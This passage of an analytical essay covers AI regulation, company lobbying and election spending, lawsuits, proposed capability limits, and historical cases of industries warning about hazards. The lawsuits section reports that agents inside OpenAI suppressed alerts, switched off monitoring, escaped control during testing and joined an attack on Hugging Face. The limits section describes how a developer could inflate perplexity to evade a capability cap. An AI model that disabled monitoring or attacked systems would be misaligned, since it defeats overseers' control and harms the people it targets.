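Before signing the act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law now covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed this version and asked for a federal law.

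Illinois restored one of the provisions that California had removed. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to pay for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit is a greater burden on a company than a duty to publish promises, because the auditor can compare those promises with what the company does.

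### Attempts to override the states

A single federal law could cancel all of these state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect developers from state rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google also wanted federal law to take priority. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal safety standard in their place.

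Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times in June. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order setting up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a single set of national rules, but Anthropic wanted to keep the state laws until Congress had passed something binding. OpenAI was willing to let a voluntary arrangement replace them, which would better suit a company that wants weak rules.

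### The money

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent $1 million (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic's spending rose to $1.97 million and OpenAI's to $1.2 million, while Nvidia spent $1.25 million (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Anthropic's lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

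Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown very quickly from $210,000 in 2023, the year it began (Washington Examiner, *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*). But companies that seldom or never warn of extinction spend far more. In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company, while Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*). Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These companies also lobby about advertising, privacy and competition law, so the totals overstate what they spend on AI lobbying.

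POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' figures above add up to $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts something the other reports leave out, so its 22% is a safer measure of growth than comparing its third-quarter total with the second-quarter figures above.

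Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The industry's money goes to two opposing networks. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), says one of its aims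 is to punish legislators who push for state AI rules.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). The $40 million is about 11 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Anthropic said nobody could use the July donation to influence a candidate's election, but a group that receives $20 million for other work can still spend more of its remaining money on elections. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

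The day after Amodei's donation became public, Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). Anthropic needed Republican support because David Sacks and President Trump had both attacked the company.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's count. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which draws on federal election records, puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all primaries. Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated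 Bores without replacing him with an opponent of AI safety laws.

Neither network gained much influence in the November elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign spending, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres and inescapable AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If he is right, the warnings undermined the public support that the industry was spending tens of millions of dollars to win. But voters had many other reasons to be annoyed. On the same night they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and people who live near a data centre can object to their electricity bills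 even if they have no opinion on whether AI could cause extinction.

### Whom the laws burden

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main demands on the largest |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, annual outside audit |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Those training with over 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety procedures, incident reports within 15 days |
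| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety procedures, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Those training with over 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports |

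The claim that these American laws shut out small rivals is mostly wrong. They don't apply to a typical AI start-up, which builds its product on someone else's model, or to a small company that trains modest models of its own. SB 53 also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so Google DeepMind can't escape the law by presenting itself as a research laboratory with few sales.

The exception is a small company that trains an enormous model. Under SB 53, a developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue still has the light duties of publishing a short report about each new model and telling the state about critical incidents. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product, so a revenue threshold would exempt it from the heavier duties. Newsom vetoed SB 1047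 because a small developer could make a dangerous model, and that objection applies even more strongly to the revenue threshold in SB 53, which he signed.

One way larger companies could still gain is through differences among state laws. A developer that operates in both California and New York has to prepare for a 15-day deadline in the first and a 72-hour deadline in the second, and from 2028 it must also satisfy an auditor in Illinois. This adds slightly to Google's advantage over a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, but very few rivals are near that threshold.

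The other possible gain is protection against a stricter law. Legislators who have just passed SB 53 may feel they have dealt with catastrophic risk and move on. The New York amendments gave developers something close to that protection by weakening the RAISE Act. The original version could have stopped a release worth billions of dollars, whereas under the final version a first offender faces a fine of at most 0.2% of the smallest covered company's annual revenue. The weaker penalties are worth far more to OpenAI and Anthropic than any damage the law might do to a start-up, and their less cautious competitors benefit just as much.

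### Lawsuits and investigations

Warnings might also help bring on lawsuits by drawing officials' attention to a company and giving them quotations to use against it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did so on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot had encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

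Warnings of extinction probably didn't prompt these lawsuits, which concern present harms. The lawsuits are also some evidence against the distraction argument, since after three years of such warnings, state officials still sued over what chatbots had done to people.

California's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI is closer to what the companies have warned about. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 cases (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)).

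Bonta uses OpenAI's own words against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two examples. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. These technical findings about OpenAI's own systems are much more useful to a prosecutor than Altman's signature on a sentence about extinction that doesn't mention any particular failure.

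A catastrophe warning could help either side in such a case. Bonta could use one to show that OpenAI knew its technology was dangerous. OpenAI could answer that it didn't hide the danger, because it had said publicly that its technology might end humanity. That defence would be weak against the claim about the 80 incidents, because the public can't learn from a general warning about AI how often OpenAI has lost control of its agents.

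The possible penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it instead decided that OpenAI had misled a million Californian users, and counted each of them, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profit from the alleged violations and change how it works. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

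The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and the company said the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. The commission began its inquiry in the summer, so September's warnings can't have prompted it. The break-ins by AI agents are a more likely cause, although years of alarming statements may have made regulators quicker to take the break-ins seriously.

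Disclosing specific failures seems to carry more legal risk than talking about extinction. This gives a company a reason to keep its warnings vague, and it fits OpenAI's behaviour in the October dismissals.

### The limits proposed in November and December 2026

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and Brockman made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

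In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal does leave the hard parts undecided. It also calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, so a developer could accept the proposal and carry on much as before until someone sets a number.

Pachocki wants to base that number on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has N tokens, then

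perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for models.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards.

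A developer could make a model score worse on perplexity without making it less capable. Suppose a developer takes a model with a perplexity of 5 and averages each of its predictions with a uniform guess among 100,000 tokens. The probability of the right token falls from 20% to just over 10%, and perplexity rises to almost 10. Yet the model still ranks every token in the same order, so its top-ranked token never changes. An inspector with full access to the model could detect this, which makes the outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September more important.

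A limit on perplexity would mainly restrict pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It would hurt whichever company leads in pretraining and help companies that are better at reinforcement learning or already have the most users. Developers that are behind, such as Meta and xAI, could catch up while the leaders were held at the limit. A Chinese developer that never signed the agreement could pass them all.

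A broader measure of capability would also restrict what a developer can gain through reinforcement learning, and it would be harder to evade. But developers would have to agree on which abilities to test and how much each should count, and every company would have reason to argue for tests on which its own models look harmless. If the final decision depended on judging each company's safeguards, Anthropic might benefit from its large safety staff and its reputation for caution. Kaplan's objections to perplexity are reasonable, but they also delay the only proposed limit defined by a simple number.

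Any agreed limit could save the leading companies money. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $30 billion on a new model mainly because the other will. If both cancel, each keeps its customers and saves $30 billion, whether or not the models would have been dangerous. A developer that canceled alone would risk losing customers to the other. Anthropic would save less than in this example because it has already committed to buying a lot of compute.

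Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. According to Gold, AI laboratories have been discussing antitrust in Washington, and Amodei's September plan asked governments to remove legal obstacles to an agreement. Both a sincere attempt to prevent a catastrophe and a cartel would need those obstacles removed, so officials could better tell them apart by looking at the agreement's terms. A cartel would have less use for an agreement that outsiders enforced and that let newcomers reach the same limit on the same conditions.

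Such an agreement is still some way off. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed, and suggests that the frontier developers are unlikely to agree on one easily.

### Which version of the capture claim fits each company

The claim that Anthropic wants strict rules to shut out small rivals fits its record very poorly. It proposed an exemption for small companies in SB 53 and asked California to soften SB 1047. Its record from 2024 to 2025 better fits the second version of the claim, that a company seeks mild rules it helps to write. It backed SB 53 when the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. But it also opposed the federal moratorium and gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards, and a company that only wanted mild rules would have had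 little reason to do either. Anthropic seems to want binding rules that it can comfortably follow. Someone who feared a catastrophe and also wanted the company to prosper would behave in much the same way.

OpenAI asked for strict rules in 2023, when no bill contained them. Since then it has opposed SB 1047, asked to be allowed to satisfy SB 53 through other agreements, and offered the federal government voluntary cooperation in return for protection from state laws. This is close to the second version, with a mild federal arrangement replacing tougher state laws. Brockman's donations are closer to the third version, in which a company wants no rules at all, but the money is his own and Leading the Future does ask for a national rulebook. It is odd that he pays to defeat legislators who regulate AI and also signs a proposal to limit superintelligence. The two would be consistent if he wants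 the developers or the federal government to set the limits instead of the states, which would leave OpenAI with more control over them.

Google fits the second version too. It asked the EU to put the heaviest duties on its customers, opposed SB 1047, and wanted federal law to override state laws. But its chief executive has said little about extinction, and Hassabis, who has said more, runs only one part of the company. Google would probably have lobbied the same way even if Hassabis had never signed a warning about it.

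Musk was the only head of a frontier developer who backed SB 1047 without first asking for it to be weakened. His support fits the first version best, since in 2024 xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI and the bill might have slowed OpenAI down. It fits sincere fear equally well, because he had been warning about AI for a decade and the bill would have applied to xAI too.

Meta and a16z have lobbied against most of these laws and have not warned of extinction, so anything they have gained from lawmakers did not come from frightening people. In 2023, Andreessen accused the large developers of buying rules that would protect them from competition. By 2026, he and Horowitz had given $50 million to a group that wants to override the state laws. Nearly all of those laws regulate only the largest developers, not start-ups. One of those developers is OpenAI, in which a16z owns shares.

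## How other industries have spoken about their hazards

Other industries have also had to decide what to say about products that could kill people, and lawsuits have since made many of their internal documents public. Comparing AI companies with these industries can show how unusual it is for a company to warn about its own product.

The cases differ in who gave the warning, whose product it concerned, and who earned money from the remedy. They are famous, so they can't show how often such warnings turn out to be right.

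| Case | Who warned | Whose product | Who stood to earn from the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, from the 1950s | Doctors and outside scientists | The cigarette companies' | Hardly anyone, since quitting is free |
| Oil, from the 1970s | Outside scientists, and Exxon's own in private | The oil companies' | Makers of other kinds of energy |
| Nuclear power, from the 1950s | Government scientists and campaigners | Reactor makers' | Builders of other power stations |
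| Michelangelo virus, 1992 | Antivirus companies | Unknown criminals' | Antivirus companies |
| Year 2000 fault | Consultants and programmers | The software industry's | Consultants and programmers |
| Thinning bones, 1990s | Doctors and drug companies | Nobody's | Drug companies |
| German battleships, 1909 | A British arms maker | A foreign competitor's | British arms makers |
| Meat, 1906 | A novelist, then federal investigators | The meatpackers' | Large packers, through restored sales |
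| Ozone layer, 1974–88 | University chemists, later DuPont | DuPont's and its competitors' | DuPont and other large chemical companies |
| US tobacco law, 2009 | Health groups, later Philip Morris | Philip Morris's and its competitors' | Sellers of less harmful products |
| Genetic engineering, 1974–75 | The scientists doing the research | Their own experiments | Almost nobody |
| AI | AI companies and outsiders | Their own and their competitors' | AI companies, in part |

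### Companies that denied the danger

Newport, who compared AI companies with an imaginary Ford, wants them to act like normal consumer product companies. The real Ford warned of fires in 2018, when it recalled about two million F-150 pickup trucks because a seat belt part could throw sparks. But Ford offered a free repair, and American law requires carmakers to report such defects. Companies that had no cheap repair to offer and no legal duty to disclose a danger have often denied it.

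Cigarette companies denied for decades that smoking was harmful. Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. After the companies' executives met at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953, the public relations expert John W. Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it. In January 1954 they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not harmful and promising to help pay for research.

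Cigarette companies set up a research committee that funded scientists and promoted those who doubted the link between smoking and cancer. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." The committee, later renamed, operated until the companies' 1998 settlement with American states required it to close. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, banned the companies from recreating it.

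Tobacco companies had reason to keep quiet about the dangers of smoking, because the best remedy was to stop buying cigarettes. An AI company has less reason to keep quiet about the dangers of AI, since it can offer its next model as part of the remedy.

Oil is a closer comparison in one respect, because the worst harm lay decades ahead and Exxon employed some of the people best able to predict it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every known global warming forecast that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers, and compared them with temperatures up to 2019.

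Ten of the 16 forecasts matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Some documents contained several versions of one forecast, and if each graph or table is counted once, ten of 12 matched. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 models by academic and government scientists.

Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of someone who predicted no warming at all:

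skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ error of predicting no change)

If the temperature rises steadily by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist predicted 0.25°C, the forecast scores 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 75%. Forecasts from the models that Exxon's scientists built or ran averaged 72%. The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Exxon expressed much more doubt in public. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not yet understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Around 1980, Exxon's own scientists had correctly estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000.

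Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares. But anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record. Exxon published some of its scientists' work, so it did not keep the science entirely secret.

Exxon's papers suggest a way to test AI companies. If executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors, their internal papers should be calmer than their public statements. Jacob Coxon said that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite pattern. California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas may produce documents that show whether he was right.

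The nuclear industry assured the public that reactors were safe, but in the 1950s reactor makers told Congress that they could not risk building them without protection from the cost of a disaster. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress limited total compensation for an accident to $560 million, 8% of the estimated property damage. Kayser-Bril's claim that the industry always minimised the risk therefore describes its publicity better than its lobbying.

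Public assurances about nuclear safety came to rely on a 1975 study for American regulators, which put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With roughly 70 reactors, that meant one meltdown in nearly 300 years. The regulators withdrew their support for the study's summary in January 1979, and in March a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown so soon after the study was about 1%.

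Nuclear reactor makers admitted the danger when doing so helped them limit their liability. If an AI company warned of catastrophe while requesting a similar limit, legislators would have good reason to suspect the request, though the danger could still be real, as it was with reactors.

### Companies that sold protection

Computer-security companies, like others that sell protection, have reason to exaggerate dangers but also to look for ones that nobody else is paid to find, and they have done both.

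Early in 1992 John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, told reporters that a virus called Michelangelo might strike as many as five million computers on 6 March. People rushed to buy antivirus programs. Later estimates put the number of computers damaged at between 10,000 and 20,000. Some owners removed the virus because of the warnings, but McAfee's highest figure could be right only if the warnings saved more than 99% of the threatened machines. His company sold shares to the public that October.

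In April 2014 engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company that sold security testing, found a flaw in OpenSSL, software that protects information sent to and from websites. A Google researcher found it independently. Codenomicon named the flaw Heartbleed and gave it a logo and a website, which was excellent publicity for the company. The flaw was also serious, because it let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of roughly half a million websites. Within days someone used it to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

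Both companies had something to gain, but outsiders could test Codenomicon's claim the day it was published, while nobody could check McAfee's forecast until the virus struck. Anthropic's claims about the software flaws that Mythos found are like Codenomicon's claim. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is more like McAfee's forecast, but it concerns a much later date.

Warnings about the year 2000 are harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager brought the problem to wide attention in a 1993 magazine article, *Doomsday 2000*, and later earned money speaking about it. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs began at about $300 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries such as Italy that had prepared much less than the United States, so some of the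 money spent on repairs was probably wasted.

But the fault was real, and it harmed people where nobody had fixed it. A computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. If AI companies' precautions succeed, people may similarly find it hard to tell whether the precautions prevented a disaster or none was coming.

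Drug companies can gain when doctors widen the definition of a disease. In 1994 a World Health Organization study group defined osteoporosis as bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for healthy young women. It called densities between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations below that average osteopenia. By that definition, about 15% of healthy young women have osteopenia, and many more older women do. Merck began selling its bone drug Fosamax in 1995 and helped put cheap bone scanners in doctors' offices. As a result, many more women learned that their bones were thinner than average.

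Pablo Alonso-Coello and colleagues calculated in the BMJ in 2008 that up to 270 women with osteopenia might have to take a drug for three years to spare one of them a broken vertebra. The drugs help people with severe bone loss much more, so osteoporosis was a sound reason to sell them, but osteopenia, which is milder, often was not. The word "catastrophe" can be broadened in the same way, as it was in the survey of AI specialists where a purely financial loss could count as one.

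Arms makers warn about other people's weapons. From 1906 H. H. Mulliner told the British government that the German company Krupp was rapidly expanding its capacity to arm warships. Mulliner was managing director of Coventry Ordnance Works, which made guns and gun mountings for battleships. His information contributed to the naval scare of 1909, when ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the most powerful type of battleship, by the spring of 1912. Britain ordered eight more dreadnoughts of its own.

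Germany had nine dreadnoughts by that spring, including battlecruisers, a faster type. Mulliner's warning had some basis, because Germany was building quickly and had promised contracts for some ships early, but the forecast was almost double the true number. His warning resembles an AI company's claim that it must build powerful AI before a less careful competitor or a hostile government does. In both cases the remedy gives the speaker more money, and the competitor's secrecy makes the claim hard to check.

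### Meatpackers in 1906

Some companies have accepted that their product was dangerous and supported a law to control it, usually after someone else had alarmed their customers.

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants, and federal investigators confirmed much of what he wrote. J. Ogden Armour, who ran one of the largest packing companies, defended the industry in a series of magazine articles. But meat sales fell in the United States and Europe, and a representative of the large packers told Congress that they had always favoured more inspection.

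The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the large meatpackers sincerely supported federal inspection. Several European countries had banned American pork in the 1880s, and an inspection law of 1891 had helped the packers win back those markets. Kolko thought they also wanted inspection to cover their smaller competitors, who sold mostly within the United States and had escaped it.

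The large packers still fought over the terms. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted them to pay for the inspectors and print a date on every can of meat. The law that President Theodore Roosevelt signed in June 1906 required no date, and taxpayers paid $3 million a year for the inspections that gave the packers a government stamp of approval.

Kolko's account explains the terms of the law well, but the alarm came from Sinclair, a socialist who wanted readers to care about the workers. The packers would have been better off without it. AI executives, by contrast, have raised the alarm about AI themselves, before most of their customers were worried.

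### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's change of position on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) comes closer to what critics suspect of AI companies. CFCs were cheap chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. The timeline below comes mostly from *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

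| Date | The science | DuPont |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight | Promises to stop production if credible research shows a significant threat; warns of the cost of hasty rules |
| Late 1970s | A National Academy of Sciences report predicts a 16% loss of ozone | Studies possible substitutes, but finds them too toxic or too expensive |
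| Early 1980s | The academy's estimates fall to 2–4% | Stops its research on substitutes; helps to found a lobby group against regulation |
| 1985–86 | British scientists discover a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | Supports an international limit on CFCs in September 1986 |
| September 1987 | Scientists still disagree about the cause of the hole | Supports the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production by the end of the century |
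| March 1988 | An expert panel finds that ozone has already fallen over the northern hemisphere | Announces that it will stop making CFCs |

DuPont's early public statements were often scornful. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes one from the 1970s that called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". In a September 1986 statement, DuPont still saw no immediate danger from CFCs at the current rate of use, but it now supported a limit because use was growing again and scientists could not say how much growth was safe. It said alternatives could be on sale in large amounts in about five years if companies had enough incentive to make them.

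Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit from restrictions on CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, which left American factories with too much capacity. For more than a decade afterwards, CFC prices rose no faster than inflation. DuPont expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies would have the skill to make them. Customers would not buy the substitutes while cheaper CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

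Customers could afford the switch from CFCs. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contained $1 of CFCs. A substitute at ten times the price would add $9 to the price of the refrigerator, less than 2%.

DuPont also feared that the United States would act alone. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, and a settlement required the agency to decide by 1986 whether to regulate CFCs. NRDC recalls in *Clean Air Warrior* that American companies would have been the only ones unable to use CFCs. A treaty would restrict their European competitors too.

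Historians dispute whether DuPont already had a good substitute when it changed its position. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. Pielke thinks the promise of substitutes made regulation easier, and the threat of regulation encouraged companies to develop them.

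Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, calls the idea that substitutes came first "simply erroneous". In his account, quoted in Grist's *No ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), DuPont and other American producers protested loudly against the 50% cut, and the important breakthroughs began in early 1988, after the treaty. He traces the story of DuPont's secret breakthrough to a 1993 article whose authors had interviewed executives at ICI, a British competitor. In a reply reproduced in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), Pielke calls Parson's claims "way overstated".

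Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes for CFCs. The number was low and flat until 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and then rose. Compared with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, patents on the substitutes increased by about 400%, or by about 135% on a second method. If companies had been hiding a breakthrough, they would probably have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty was signed, but Dugoua found a gradual rise rather than a sudden jump.

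This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough, but it is little evidence of what DuPont's managers expected, because a company can support a race before it has finished the product it hopes to win with. DuPont had experience from the 1970s and could outspend its competitors. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that it committed more than $30 million to research on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest effort in the industry. DuPont most likely responded to the science and the threat of American rules, and chose the response that gave it the best chance of making money.

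DuPont could not control what followed from the CFC regulation it had helped to start. Electronics companies began cleaning their circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. When a company helps to start regulation, the rules may later go further than it wanted.

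DuPont's financial interests are a poor guide to whether CFCs were dangerous. Those interests favored doubting the danger in the 1970s and stressing it by 1988, but CFCs were destroying ozone throughout. Someone who dismissed the danger in 1988 because DuPont might profit from the remedy would have been wrong.

### Philip Morris and the law of 2009

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, took much longer to change. In 1999, 45 years after the Frank Statement, it acknowledged on its website that medical experts overwhelmingly agreed that smoking causes lung cancer. Soon afterwards it began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

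Philip Morris also tried to influence the advice the FDA received. The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, for a report on tobacco products that might be less harmful. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* uses internal documents to show how Philip Morris approached the committee writing the report and argued that it should hear from everyone with a stake, including the industry. Lawyers and consultants helped prepare the company's message. The tobacco companies were satisfied with the report and planned how to use its recommendations.

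In June 2009, President Barack Obama signed a law that let the FDA regulate cigarettes, restricted advertising and required approval for new products. Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States. Its competitors, who would find it harder to win customers through advertising or new brands, called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. The law also barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or removing all their nicotine.

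But the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Cancer Society also supported the law, much as Baptists and bootleggers, in Bruce Yandle's example, both supported laws closing liquor stores on Sundays. Philip Morris's support was a good reason to read the bill carefully, but not to conclude that it would fail to protect smokers.

An AI company that backs a law would benefit in the same way if the law made it harder for newcomers to release models. The American AI laws passed so far mostly exempt small companies, so they protect the leading companies less than the tobacco law did.

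### Scientists at Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, which would be strictest for the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on their advice in 1976.

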